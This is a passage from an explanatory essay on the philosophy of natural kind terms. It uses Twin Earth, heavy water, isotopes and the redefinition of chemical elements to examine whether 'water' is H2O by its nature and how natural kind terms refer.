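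Describing a substance only as the cause of certain effects may often pick out too much. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* discusses phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If "phlogiston" had meant only "whatever causes combustion", it would have referred to oxygen, and the chemists would have been right that phlogiston exists. Stathis Psillos therefore added a description of how the thing is supposed to produce its effects. But this description still fits oxygen if it has too little detail, and if it has too much, words such as "electron" refer to nothing, because early physicists also had false beliefs about how electrons behave. Hao proposes describing the experiment in which scientists first detected or isolated the thing. Joseph Priestley obtained a gas in 1774 by focusing sunlight on mercuric oxide, and chemists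 can still make oxygen that way, so Hao holds that Priestley referred to oxygen even though he called it "dephlogisticated air" and explained it wrongly.

Hao's account applies only to unobservable things, but the mixed lakes raised the same problem of too much or too little detail for "water".

Michael Devitt raises a more fundamental objection, which Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, summarises as the charge of "passing the referential buck". The description of water contains the words "stuff", "causes" and "experiences". If those words refer through further descriptions, we have to ask how the words in those descriptions refer, and at some point something other than a description has to connect words to things.

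Lewis agreed. He argued that if descriptions alone fixed reference for a whole language at once, almost any theory would come out true under some interpretation. Something outside the theory has to rule interpretations out. Adding a causal theory of reference to the descriptions would not do this, because that theory's own words could also be reinterpreted. Lewis's solution was the preference for natural classes, which he took to constrain reference whether or not anyone believes in it. His descriptivism is therefore deliberately incomplete. It explains how people who already have a language can add "water" to it, which is enough for Twin Earth, where both Oscars already speak English.

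### Whose word "water" is

Scott Soames objected that how people on Twin Earth use "water" is irrelevant to what the English word means. Their word is a different one that sounds the same, and the English word refers to H2O wherever anyone utters it. Block and Stalnaker made a related point. To find out what "water" would have referred to in another world, one has to decide what makes a word in that world the same word as ours. If the same spelling is enough, the word might mean anything. If it must have the same referent, it never refers to XYZ. Requiring some shared descriptive meaning would assume what two-dimensionalists need to establish.

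Chalmers replies that the words used in the other world are irrelevant. The primary intension concerns what people here should conclude if they discover that their own lakes hold XYZ. It is defined even for a world without speakers, since people can consider the hypothesis that nobody has ever said anything. This reply resolves the dilemma, but it depends entirely on there being something that people here should conclude.

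Soames also raised problems about belief reports. Suppose an English speaker says "Oscar2 believes that water is wet". If Oscar2's belief only had to share a primary intension with "water is wet", the report would be true, although Oscar2 has never come across any water. Chalmers also requires the secondary intensions to match, which makes the report false. He adds that the believer must think of the substance in a suitable way, and that what counts as suitable varies with context.

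In *Substance and Significance* (2023), Soames keeps Kripke's explanation of why chemists had to discover a necessary truth. The explanation requires only a term that rigidly designates a thing and an essential property of that thing that people cannot know about without evidence. This is simpler than positing two intensions, but it assumes that the term already designates one thing, and after a split people need to know which thing, if any, the term designated.

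### Whether the verdicts exist in advance

Block and Stalnaker mainly questioned the verdicts themselves. They accepted that speakers intend "water" to name a natural kind, but suggested that this condition can lapse if what speakers call "water" turns out not to be a single kind. They argued that people can't know what to say in that case just by knowing the language. It depends on considerations such as simplicity and changing existing usage as little as possible. Even verdicts reached by reflection alone draw on theories that people have absorbed from a scientific culture. Polger explains in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that the dispute matters to the philosophy of mind because some arguments against physicalism contrast consciousness with substances like water, whose properties supposedly follow from physics.

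Chalmers and Jackson reply that people don't need a prior background belief, for example that the world is fairly simple, to justify their decisions about what to call "water". If people can still decide what is water in a hypothetical world that is not simple, the belief can't be what justifies their decision, because they have given it up for the sake of the example. If the belief helps only with simple worlds, a full description of such a world already implies that it is simple, and people can take this from the description.

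The argument shows at most that a verdict needs no outside evidence, not that everyone who uses the word would reach the same one. Chalmers and Jackson allow that upbringing can give people concepts with different patterns of application, so if two chemists disagree about the mixed lakes, one explanation is that they had slightly different concepts of water all along. Since that explanation is always available, it is hard to see what disagreement could count against the theory.

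Chalmers and Jackson also concede that our concepts are probably indeterminate to a high degree. Their example, from Block and Stalnaker, is "rheumatism". Doctors found several diseases behind one set of symptoms, and the word came to apply to the symptoms. Chalmers and Jackson accept that it may have been equally rational to keep the word for the most common disease. They regard such cases as exceptions and think that the facts usually determine how a word applies. That may be true of scientific discoveries in general, but one would expect exceptions when an apparently single kind turns out to be several.

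In his 2004 paper, Jackson makes a similar concession about Twin Earth itself. He thinks that before Putnam wrote, ordinary speakers had not decided whether H2O is water in any form or only when it has enough of the familiar surface properties, and that they were equally undecided about XYZ. They might just as well have treated water as one form of H2O, as diamond is one form of carbon. In his view, Putnam's advocacy moved philosophers towards one of two available uses. If he is right, premise 4 is true of the word as most philosophers now use it, but in 1750 it was not settled whether either Oscar's word applied to the liquid on the other planet.

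## Pointing at a sample: the qua problem, isotopes and heavy water

On Kripke's picture, people can name water by pointing at a glass of it, without first finding the right description. But the stuff in the glass belongs to many kinds. It is a liquid, a compound of hydrogen, H2O, a particular mix of isotopes, and a drink. Isotopes are atoms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The nucleus of an ordinary hydrogen atom is a single proton, while a deuterium atom also has a neutron and weighs about twice as much. Heavy water, or D2O, has deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen.

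These kinds have different members:

| "The same kind as this" means | Ice frozen from the glass | Methanol | Heavy water |
|---|---|---|---|
| a liquid | no | yes | yes |
| a compound of hydrogen | yes | yes | yes |
| H2O, whatever the isotopes | yes | no | yes |
| H2O with this mix of isotopes | yes | no | no |
| an everyday drink | no | no | no |

A teacher could make the same gesture with any of the five in mind. This is the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Something has to determine that people name the sample as H2O, say, and not as a liquid. John Dupré raised the difficulty in 1981 for the names of plants and animals. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who favour a causal theory, discussed it in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987). Their example is the echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate (quoted in Reinikainen 2024, *Defending the pure causal-historical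 theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*). They wanted to know how people manage to name echidnas, and did not seriously doubt that they do. With isotopes, it is also doubtful which kind people named.

### Narrowing down the kinds

Devitt and Sterelny's own response is to bring back some description. The person who names a kind thinks of it as a liquid, say, or a species, and this excludes rival kinds. Putnam's sameL relation already included such a category, since it holds only between liquids. The category has to be informative, because "that kind of thing" excludes nothing, but an informative category may exclude too much. Chemists who ask how much water there is on Mars count the ice, which "liquid" excludes. "Chemical substance" includes ice but doesn't settle whether heavy water is the same substance as ordinary water.

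Reinikainen adds that the repair starts a regress. If people can name cats only by thinking of them as an animal species, they must already have a way to refer to animal species, which would need a marker of its own. Children also learn "dog" before "animal". Devitt accused descriptivists of "passing the referential buck", but his own marker is open to the same charge.

Another repair, also Devitt's, relies on many samples. People have repeatedly applied the word "water" to rivers, wells, rain and the sea, and a kind remains a candidate only if all of these samples belong to it. Seawater rules out "drink", and ice rules out "liquid" if people call it water too. The samples also rule out any exact mix of isotopes, because some Antarctic snow has little more than half as much deuterium as seawater. But more samples can rule out only kinds that are too narrow. All the samples consist mainly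 of a hydrogen compound, so adding more of them cannot rule out that wider kind. And since nobody before the 1930s had a bottle of heavy water to point at, past samples fit both H2O of any isotope and H2O in which nearly all the hydrogen is light.

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in a paper of 2000, dealt with the wider kinds by adding foils, which are things that do not belong to the kind. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their formula. It starts from a range of samples, a range of foils, and a list of properties φ₁, …, φₙ. Each sample has all of the properties, and each foil lacks at least one. The word then refers to

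{x : x has C},

where C is an inner constitution that is among the causes of every φᵢ in every sample and that no foil has. If methanol is a foil, C can't be merely the presence of hydrogen. Speakers do not need to know what C is. They conjecture that it exists, and if it doesn't, the word refers to nothing.

The formula doesn't specify how precisely to state the properties. If φ₁ is "freezes on a cold night", being H2O is enough to explain it. If φ₁ is "freezes at 0 °C", the lightness of the hydrogen is also among the causes, because heavy water freezes at 3.8 °C. Someone who recognises water by its freezing in winter has no reason to prefer either wording, yet the choice affects whether D2O counts as water.

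Reinikainen tries to use explanation to settle which kind a term names, without relying on any description in the speaker's mind. He borrows the idea of a "super-explanatory" property, which explains most of a thing's other properties and why they occur together. On his account, "cat" names cats and not mammals because being a cat explains nearly all the features that the speaker perceives, whereas being a mammal explains only some of them. This reasoning favours the narrower kind, which is awkward for isotopes. Being light water explains everything that being H2O explains, and the exact freezing point as well. If only easily perceived features count, the two properties explain equally much, and the reasoning favours neither. Reinikainen mentions that a set of features might have two super-explanatory properties, but leaves this possibility for further study.

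### Newton's "mass" and partial reference

Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that some terms refer partially to each of two things. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his view, there is sometimes no determinate fact about which of the two a term refers to. His example was "mass" as Newton used it. Physicists since Einstein have distinguished two quantities. The proper mass m₀ of a body is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass m increases with its speed v:

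m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of proper mass. He also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. At the speeds he could measure, the two quantities are almost equal.

Kuhn had drawn a more radical lesson from the same change of theory. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he argued that the laws physicists derive from Einstein's theory for slow bodies look like Newton's laws but are not the same laws. Field's proposal lets us say that Newton was right about a good deal. It counts a simple sentence as true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

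The two readings of "water" might be "H2O of any isotope" and "light H2O". "Water puts out fires" is true on both readings, and "methanol is water" is false on both. "Heavy water is water" is true only on the first, so it was neither true nor false before chemists settled the matter. Lewis described reference to equally good candidates in much the same way. Partial reference explains how people could say true things about water without having chosen a reading, but it doesn't help someone who now has to label a bottle of D2O.

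### How the elements got their numbers

Chemists had to choose between such readings soon after 1913. For most of the nineteenth century, atomic weight and chemical behaviour seemed to pick out the same elements. John Dalton taught that all atoms of an element are identical. Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, reasoned that an element must keep some property from one compound to another, that this property determines its behaviour, and that it is atomic weight. Wray and Andersen (2019), in *Reporting the discovery of new chemical elements*, compare the announcement of neon in 1898, when chemists identified elements by weight, with that of hafnium in 1923, when they used atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus.

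Research on radioactivity separated the two criteria. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* explains the displacement law, which Kasimir Fajans published slightly before Frederick Soddy did. An atom that emits an alpha particle moves two places to the left in the periodic table, and an atom that emits a beta particle moves one place to the right. An alpha particle also takes away about four units of weight, while a beta particle takes away almost none. Radium has atomic number 88 and weight 226, and on the way to its stable end product it gives off five alpha and four beta particles:

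place: 88 − (5 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 82

weight: 226 − (5 × 4) = 206

The end product, then called radium G, shares place 82 in the periodic table with lead. It reacts like lead but has a lower atomic weight than ordinary lead, whose atomic weight is about 207.2. Soddy found over forty substances in ten places of the table, and he called those that share a place "isotopes".

He wasn't consistent about what to call them. In one 1913 paper, as Schloeder shows, he described the forty as distinct elements. In another he predicted that all such end products should be "lead", and added that his colleague Alexander Russell had taken radium G to be a different element that could not be separated from lead. *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements*, a Scientific American article of the period, took a position between these two, calling the chemical element a "type of element" whose members are alike only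 chemically.

There were several reasons to define elements by atomic number. Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements allowed physicists to number the places in the periodic table, and the number turned out to be the charge on the nucleus. In 1916 the chemist Friedrich Paneth proposed nuclear charge as the defining property of an element, because isotopes with the same charge undergo the same reactions. He also pointed out that if chemists kept defining elements by weight, they could make as many elements as they liked by mixing samples of lead in different proportions. For example, mixing lead of weight 207.2 with lead of weight 206.0 could produce a material of weight 206.6, which would have to count as a third element.

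Chlorine raises a similar difficulty. Its atomic weight of about 35.5 is an average over two isotopes, one of weight 35 (76 per cent) and one of weight 37 (24 per cent), so no chlorine atom has the weight that was supposed to define the element. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, notes the irony that chemists could preserve Mendeleev's table only by changing the property that defined each element's place in it.

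In 1923, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry moved to redefine "element" by nuclear charge. Some chemists had resisted because nuclear charge seemed to belong to physics and have little bearing on chemistry, and because the change meant giving up Dalton's idea that all atoms of an element are identical. The argument started again in the 1930s, after the discovery of deuterium. Ida Noddack pointed out that electrolysis separates light hydrogen from heavy hydrogen, so the two are not chemically identical, and she proposed a system of about 260 isotope-elements.

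### Discovery or decision

According to Hendry, the names of the elements have picked out nuclear charges since the eighteenth century, and chemists discovered this only after learning that atoms have nuclei. He argues that Antoine Lavoisier intended names such as "oxygen" and "hydrogen" to apply to things that can be components of other substances, that survive chemical change, and whose presence explains how their compounds behave. Weight and charge both survive chemical change, but charge determines the arrangement of the electrons, and with it nearly all of an atom's chemistry. Weight has much less effect. The two isotopes of chlorine, for example, react at rates that differ by a factor of only about 1.01. Lavoisier's method of preparing hydrogen also collected atoms with one proton regardless of their weight.

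Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, rejects the traditional view that scientists discover the essences of kinds people have already named. He holds that earlier usage was indeterminate about isotopes and that chemists settled the matter by decision.

Hendry has a good case for the names that Lavoisier introduced and a weaker one for "lead", which Soddy and Russell applied differently. "Lead", "gold" and "iron" are ancient words, and Hendry concedes that a name used without Lavoisier's intentions may have had a partly indeterminate extension. His argument also depends on how much of a compound's behaviour the element is supposed to explain. Nuclear charge is enough to explain most of it, but to explain all of it, atomic weight also matters a little, and more for hydrogen, as Noddack's example shows. Lavoisier had no occasion to choose between "most" and "all". Paneth's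 appeal to shared reactions shows that atomic number suited the purpose for which chemists had been using element names. It doesn't show that atomic number defined those names from the start, even if it suited that purpose better than rival definitions.

Schloeder uses the same episode to argue for open texture. The term comes from Friedrich Waismann, who asked in 1945 what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Open texture differs from vagueness, because there need be no borderline cases. "Mother" was not vague, but past use of the word did not settle whether it applied to the woman who provides the egg or the woman who bears the child, since nobody could separate the two roles. In outline, Schloeder's argument about lead runs as follows:

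1. If "lead" already referred to everything with a certain inner constitution, it was already a fact that radium G was lead, or that it was not.
2. If there was such a fact, chemists ought to have discovered it and not decided it.
3. Chemists proceeded as they ought.
4. They decided it.
5. So "lead" did not already refer to everything with a certain inner constitution.

To support step 4, he reports that chemists spoke of both "isotopes of elements" and "isotopic elements" for about a decade, and that he found no trace of a debate over which was correct. The second claim is too strong. Hendry describes a prolonged debate over the redefinition, and Nye (2015) mentions an earlier one about the nature of isotopes, in which Fajans opposed Paneth and George de Hevesy. But the objections Hendry reports concern how chemists should define an element, not what "lead" had always meant, so a weaker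 version of step 4 still holds.

Step 2 is harder to defend. Suppose "lead" already referred to everything with 82 protons, and chemists had followed Russell anyway. The sentence "radium G is lead" would have changed from true to false, and Schloeder thinks that redefining words to get rid of inconvenient facts is bad science. But radium G would still have had 82 protons and reacted like ordinary lead. Chemists could have stated both facts in other words, so they had little reason to care which sentence expressed them. Their indifference to the word's history is therefore what we would expect whether or not the word already had a fixed extension.

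Schloeder does not think Field's partial reference rescues the causal theory. If "lead" partially referred to each of its isotopes, then "radium G is lead" was neither true nor false. He counts this as a further fact that chemists ought to have respected, perhaps by giving up "lead" as the name of an element. That seems to ask too much, because if past use left open whether radium G was lead, chemists could settle the question without disregarding any fact.

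### The planet with a heavy-water ocean

Heavy water raises the same question about the everyday word "water". In seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium. Most of these deuterium atoms are in mixed molecules, HDO, and only about one molecule in 41 million is D2O. An ordinary glass of water still contains about 200 million billion D2O molecules, so people had been pointing at a little heavy water ever since they began using the word. Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium in 1931, and G. N. Lewis prepared nearly pure heavy water two years later.

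In bulk, heavy water is easy to tell from ordinary water with a thermometer or a balance. It freezes at 3.8 °C, boils at 101.4 °C and is about 11 per cent denser, and a cube of heavy ice sinks in ordinary water. The biological differences are larger. According to Hendry, heavy water slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, which is enough to kill fish. Rats given nothing else to drink die when it has replaced about half the water in their bodies. Some bacteria and algae can grow in it, though slowly. When the two liquids are mixed, their molecules exchange hydrogen atoms, and equal amounts soon become about half HDO.

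Hendry retells a story that LaPorte built on these facts. Scientists who trained before the discovery of isotopes travel to a planet where heavy water fills the rivers and lakes. Fish they put into it from Earth soon die, and the scientists conclude from this and other differences that the liquid is not water. Meanwhile, chemists at home discover isotopes and decide that deuterium is hydrogen and that heavy water is water. Unlike Putnam in the case of XYZ, LaPorte thinks that neither group is mistaken, because their shared past use of "water" had not settled whether heavy water counts as water.

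Hendry replies that heavy water is water, and was water before anyone decided so. Hydrogen is an extreme case, he points out. Adding a neutron doubles the weight of a hydrogen atom, whereas adding two to a chlorine atom increases its weight by only about 6 per cent, and the effects of isotopes on reactions shrink as atoms get heavier. Chemists who looked at all the elements together would therefore find it natural to ignore the neutrons. Hendry grants that this shows only that it was sensible to decide that heavy water is water. He returns to Lavoisier to show that there was nothing to decide. If "hydrogen" always applied by nuclear charge, deuterium always was hydrogen, and D2O is water as long as the same interests govern the names of compounds.

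That last condition is doubtful for most people who have used the word "water", since they wanted something to drink, wash in or keep fish in. However, the dead fish do not show that their word did not apply to heavy water. Many river fish die in seawater, which everyone calls water. One can reply that removing the salt makes seawater drinkable, while heavy water cannot be made drinkable by removing anything. But ordinary speakers had no more reason than Lavoisier to decide whether that difference matters.

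The condition is easier to grant for LaPorte's travellers, because they are trained scientists. Suppose they pass an electric current through liquid from the alien sea. They collect oxygen and a second gas that burns to form the same liquid and forms the same compounds as hydrogen, but weighs twice as much. Its reactions suggest that it is hydrogen, but its atomic weight of 2 suggests a new element, and their teachers had treated both reactions and weight as ways to identify an element. On Hendry's account, the travellers are wrong if they classify the gas by weight, even though Mendeleev had said that weight determined an element's behaviour. LaPorte's account fits their position better, because no chemist had yet needed to say which criterion should take priority if the two conflicted.

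## Is water H2O by its nature?

Philosophers who disagree about heavy water mostly agree that ordinary water is H2O. Kripke, and at first Putnam, added that nothing else could have been water, and they seemed to reach this result by thinking about how the word refers. In *Reference and Essence* (1981), the philosopher Nathan Salmon asked how a theory about words could reveal the nature of a liquid. His reconstruction of the argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

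1. Reference premise: in any possible world, something is a sample of water if and only if it is the same substance as *this* actual sample.
2. Chemical premise: this sample has the structure H2O.
3. Substance premise: being the same substance as something consists in having the same chemical structure.
4. Conclusion: in any possible world, every sample of water has the structure H2O.

The reference premise is in effect Putnam's definition (2′), and chemists established the chemical premise. Salmon argued that neither the theory of reference nor chemistry supplies the substance premise. As the lake of XYZ showed, someone can accept the reference premise and still judge whether something is the same substance by its look, taste and behaviour, so the theory of reference gives no reason to judge by structure instead.

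Chemical analysis does not establish whether water is H2O by its nature. Chemists have found that samples of water share a structure, but the samples also share a boiling point and a density, and analysing more of them will not show which of these properties water could have lacked.

The argument needs only half of the substance premise, that samples of the same substance must have the same structure. The other half, that samples with the same structure must be the same substance, matters to whether everything with the formula H2O is water. Someone who thinks that water must be both H2O and drinkable accepts the first half and rejects the second.

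### Half a century without a formula

Chemists took about fifty years to agree on the chemical premise. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H2O, 16 times. Weighing cannot decide between them, because any formula HₙO fits the result as long as

weight of an oxygen atom / weight of a hydrogen atom = 8n.

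John Dalton chose the formula HO for water on the principle that atoms combine in the simplest way. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro argued for H2O from the fact that two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. His argument works only if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules and the atoms in hydrogen and oxygen gas come in pairs, which many chemists doubted. Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) follows the dispute into the 1860s, when most chemists settled on H2O.

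Chemists who wrote HO and chemists who wrote H2O were disagreeing about the same liquid. This fits the reference premise, since they could talk about water without knowing its structure. It is not evidence for the substance premise, because they could also have identified the same liquid by its surface properties.

### Two principles about substances

The substance premise therefore needs support of its own. Tahko (2015), in *Natural Kind Essentialism Revisited*, distinguishes two principles that discussions of Twin Earth run together:

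IDENT: necessarily, two samples are the same chemical substance if and only if they have the same microstructure.

INST: necessarily, microstructures and sets of chemical properties match one to one.

IDENT is close to Salmon's substance premise, and people who deny that XYZ is water rely on it. But the Twin Earth story also requires INST to be false, because H2O and XYZ have different microstructures and the same chemical properties. Tahko asks why microstructure should decide whether something is water if two microstructures could produce all the same properties. The only answer he finds in the literature is an intuition that many philosophers of chemistry do not share.

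He therefore recommends defending INST, which he thinks has reasonable empirical support. If INST is true, two samples with the same microstructure also have the same chemical properties, so no difference remains that could make them different substances.

This makes IDENT safer, but it does not show that microstructure is what makes water water. Write M(x) for the microstructure of a sample x and P(x) for its chemical properties. INST says that

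M(x) = M(y) ↔ P(x) = P(y).

So if samples are the same substance exactly when M(x) = M(y), they are also the same substance exactly when P(x) = P(y). Classifying substances by their chemical properties would always give the same result as classifying them by microstructure. INST also rules out Twin Earth, the one case in which the two classifications would have differed.

### Whether externalism needs the premise

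Salmon argued that a theory of reference does not yield the substance premise. Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argue that Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference depends on that premise. On that theory, "water" applies to whatever is the same substance as the local samples, so the word has no definite extension until something determines what counts as the same substance. To determine this, Kripke and Putnam relied on a hidden structure that all the samples share in every possible world and that explains their surface properties. Häggqvist and Wikforss argue that science does not support belief in such structures. They would return to the view that a cluster of weighted descriptions determines what the word applies to. Those descriptions could include properties that nobody can observe directly.

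Raatikainen replies in *Natural Kind Terms Again* (2021) that externalists need much less. It only has to be possible for two kinds to differ in a way that nobody can yet detect, and for people to name one of them before they have a reliable test for it. One of his examples is "mountain sickness", which killed miners in parts of central Europe from the sixteenth century. Doctors identified it as lung cancer in 1879, and scientists later traced it to radon, a gas discovered only in 1899. People had talked about the disease for centuries before anyone could describe its nature.

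A causal descriptivist could say that speakers had a description all along, such as "whatever is killing the miners here". Raatikainen answers that a description used to introduce a word need not become its meaning. Someone can talk about uranium, for example, without knowing that the Romans used it to colour glass yellow.

Another of his examples supports his view less well. Around 2010, genetic studies led biologists to conclude that the African elephant was two species, the bush elephant and the forest elephant. This shows that two kinds can differ in a hidden way, but not that the hidden difference limited what the old name applied to, since people still call both species African elephants.

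Raatikainen also accepts that a word may refer partially to two kinds, as Field proposed for "mass", and that scientists sometimes settle a boundary by convention. His version of externalism survives the objection of Häggqvist and Wikforss because he claims only that speakers can refer to a kind whose nature they do not know. On his view, the nature of their samples need not determine what the word covers after a split.

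McDowell also accepts externalism without essences, but he thinks that without them Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth was unjustified. Putnam himself wavered about essences. In 1980 he wrote that people would call a liquid "water" in another possible world if it had similar properties but consisted of H20O10 molecules. By 1990 he held that two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws of nature, and he took composition as the test.

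Putnam's argument needed a single relation of being the same substance, but McDowell, drawing on Curiel, argues that there are several. In the theory of fluid flow, any liquid with water's density, viscosity and similar quantities is the same fluid as water, while ice is not. Chemists count ice as the same substance. In the theory of elementary particles, water may not belong to any well-defined kind. So "same composition" means little until someone specifies a level of detail. Past use of the word "water" helps to choose one, since people who called ice "frozen water" were already ignoring how well it flowed.

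### Ions, clusters and boiling

The substance premise also assumes that "the structure H2O" describes something that all samples of water have. Putnam wrote in 1975 that "water" applies to all wholes consisting of H2O molecules, "or something like that". A glass of the purest water does not consist only of H2O molecules, because some of them exchange a hydrogen nucleus and become ions, which are electrically charged:

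2 H2O ⇌ H3O⁺ + OH⁻

At 25 °C, a litre of pure water contains about 10⁻⁷ moles of each ion, a mole being about 6 × 10²³ particles. The litre weighs 997 grams and a mole of water weighs 18.015 grams, so it contains

997 / 18.015 ≈ 55.3 moles of H2O.

The fraction of molecules that have lost a hydrogen nucleus at any moment is therefore

10⁻⁷ / 55.3 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁹,

or about two in a billion. About as many have gained one. Hoefer and Martí, in *Water has a microstructural essence after all* (2019), put the ratio of ions to molecules at about 10⁻⁷, which is their concentration in moles per litre and makes them look roughly fifty times as common as they are. Even so, a quarter-litre glass contains some 15 million billion ions of each sort.

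Unlike an impurity such as a trace of salt, these ions cannot be removed for good, because more form from the remaining molecules. They also help to explain how water conducts electricity. Charge can enter one end of a chain of linked molecules and leave at the other without any single particle travelling its whole length.

Water molecules also constantly exchange hydrogen atoms, as the web page *liquid water* describes. In pure water, a particular set of three atoms stays together for only about a millisecond, so after a second hardly any molecule has the same atoms. Hydrogen bonds, which are weaker than the bonds inside a molecule, link the molecules into clusters that keep breaking up and re-forming.

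Many of water's familiar properties depend on these links. A single molecule has no boiling point, because boiling is a change in how many molecules hold together. Hydrogen sulphide molecules are similar, with sulphur in place of oxygen, but they attract one another less strongly, so hydrogen sulphide boils at about −60 °C.

"Same microstructure" can therefore mean several things, with different results:

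| What counts as the microstructure | Ice and liquid water | Ethanol and dimethyl ether | Water and a 2:1 mixture of hydrogen and oxygen gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| the proportions of the elements | same | same | same |
| the arrangement of all the particles | different | different | different |
| the kind of molecule that the stuff forms from | same | different | different |

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether both contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the ratio 2:6:1. But their atoms are connected differently, and ethanol boils at 78.4 °C while dimethyl ether boils at −24.9 °C. Chemists count them as two substances, but count ice and liquid water as one. Only the bottom row of the table matches these classifications throughout.

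### Hendry's repair

Hendry proposed something like the bottom row in 2006. On his view, water is either single H2O molecules or what forms when those molecules come together and interact. This process uses up some of the molecules, as cooking uses up ingredients, so ions and clusters are part of what it is to be liquid water, and their presence is consistent with its being H2O.

The philosopher of science Joyce Havstad objected that "interact" is too broad, because some H2O molecules might undergo a nuclear reaction and turn into neon and fluorine, which are not water. Hendry can exclude this case, because he requires the hydrogen and oxygen nuclei to survive. But at about 3,000 °C, more than half the molecules in steam break up into hydrogen, oxygen and fragments. The nuclei survive, and the mixture formed from interacting H2O molecules. If this mixture isn't water, the definition also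 has to limit the conditions under which the molecules interact.

Hendry (2023), in *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry*, gives three reasons for thinking that chemists classify substances by microstructure. First, they name compounds by how the atoms are connected. The full name of the explosive TNT, for instance, specifies where three groups of atoms attach to a ring of carbon. Second, they explain reactions by showing, step by step, how one structure turns into another. Third, he thinks no other system of classification fits what they do.

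These reasons concern how chemists classify, and the substance premise is a stronger claim. Hendry rejects the inference from reference to essence because chemists who examined samples of water found that they shared many properties besides their structure. The philosopher of chemistry Jaap van Brakel had asked why krypton's atomic number, 36, should make it the element it is, rather than its spectrum, for example. Hendry answers that the atomic number helps to explain the spectrum, but not vice versa. Similarly, the structure of H2O molecules helps to explain water's boiling point. He adds that chemists make water by producing a population of interacting H2O molecules.

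This is a good reason to classify substances by structure, but it does not fully justify the substance premise. The number of neutrons also helps to explain how a substance behaves, so the order of explanation alone does not justify ignoring isotopes. And even if structure explains water's behaviour in the actual world, it does not follow that water has that structure in every possible world.

### Counting substances with a thermometer

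Paul Needham has argued that nobody needs microstructure to tell substances apart. In *Microessentialism* (2011), he objects that the opposite view "has never been properly supported by argument". His own criterion comes from thermodynamics, the theory of heat, and in particular from the phase rule of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs:

F = C − P + 2.

Here P is the number of phases present, such as solid, liquid and gas, and C is the number of independent substances. F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that someone can vary without making a phase disappear. For pure water with ice, liquid and vapour all present,

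F = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0,

so the three can exist together at only one temperature and pressure, called the triple point. For water it is 0.01 °C at about 612 pascals, less than a hundredth of normal air pressure. If salt is dissolved in the liquid, C is 2 and F is 1, and the temperature at which the three phases coexist varies with the saltiness. An experimenter can thus find out whether a liquid is one substance or two without knowing anything about molecules.

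The phase rule also deals neatly with the ions. Liquid water contains three kinds of particle (H2O, H3O⁺ and OH⁻), but one reaction connects them and the positive and negative charges must balance. Each of these facts removes one independent quantity:

C = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

So the rule counts pure water as one substance, however many kinds of particle it contains.

Needham's criterion might even distinguish water from XYZ. If the two liquids had the same triple point, a chemist could still mix them. A mixture of two substances usually freezes over a range of temperatures. If this one did, that would show that the liquids were different, even if each behaved like water on its own. If the mixture behaved in every respect like pure water, the criterion would give no reason to count two substances. Someone who accepts the criterion can therefore deny that XYZ is water only if some experiment can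 distinguish the two liquids.

Hendry objects that thermodynamic tests distinguish too many substances. Hydrogen molecules come in two forms, depending on whether the spins of their two nuclei are aligned or opposed. The forms readily turn into each other, and chemists call both hydrogen, but they are two substances by these tests. Silver atoms also count as two substances when a magnet splits a beam of them by spin. Needham accepts that his criterion divides substances more finely than chemists do, and he counts different isotopes of an element as different substances. His criterion therefore shows that people can count substances without referring to microstructure, but it does not capture what chemists mean by "substance".

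Hendry also argues that chemists treat water's thermodynamic behaviour as something it could have lacked. Textbooks call its boiling point "abnormally high", which he takes to imply that water would boil at a much lower temperature without hydrogen bonds. That would make no sense if its boiling point were part of what made it water. But the textbooks may only be comparing water with similar compounds, such as hydrogen sulphide. A chemist can find water's boiling point surprising without having a view about what water would be like under other laws of nature.

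### How much one molecule explains

Hoefer and Martí, unlike Needham, think that Kripke and Putnam were right about water and merely left out details. In their fuller version, water consists mainly of H2O molecules, along with ions and clusters in proportions that depend on temperature and pressure. They argue that a sample settles into a stable microstructure at a given temperature and pressure, and that this follows from the fact that water consists mainly of H2O molecules. They consider that fact essential.

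Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, replies that this makes "the microstructure of water" as uninformative as "the microstructure of Borneo", which also exists and could in principle be described. He explains water's behaviour mainly by the interactions among molecules, and notes that temperature and pressure determine how the molecules are arranged. He thinks it is premature to claim that these interactions follow from the structure of a single molecule.

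He overstates one of his arguments when he writes that most of the particles in a body of water do not belong to H2O molecules, if molecules linked by hydrogen bonds don't count. Hydrogen bonds are much weaker than the bonds inside a molecule, and chemists ordinarily say that an H2O molecule linked to others in this way is still an H2O molecule.

His complaint about explanation also conflicts with Curiel's claim, which McDowell quotes, that scientists can calculate many of water's properties from its molecular make-up. Francesco Paesani and colleagues built a computer model called MB-pol from quantum calculations on very small groups of water molecules, and it reproduces many properties of liquid water and ice. This supports Hoefer and Martí's view that water's behaviour follows from facts about H2O molecules. But the calculations include how molecules affect one another, so Häggqvist is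 right that the structure of one isolated molecule explains much less.

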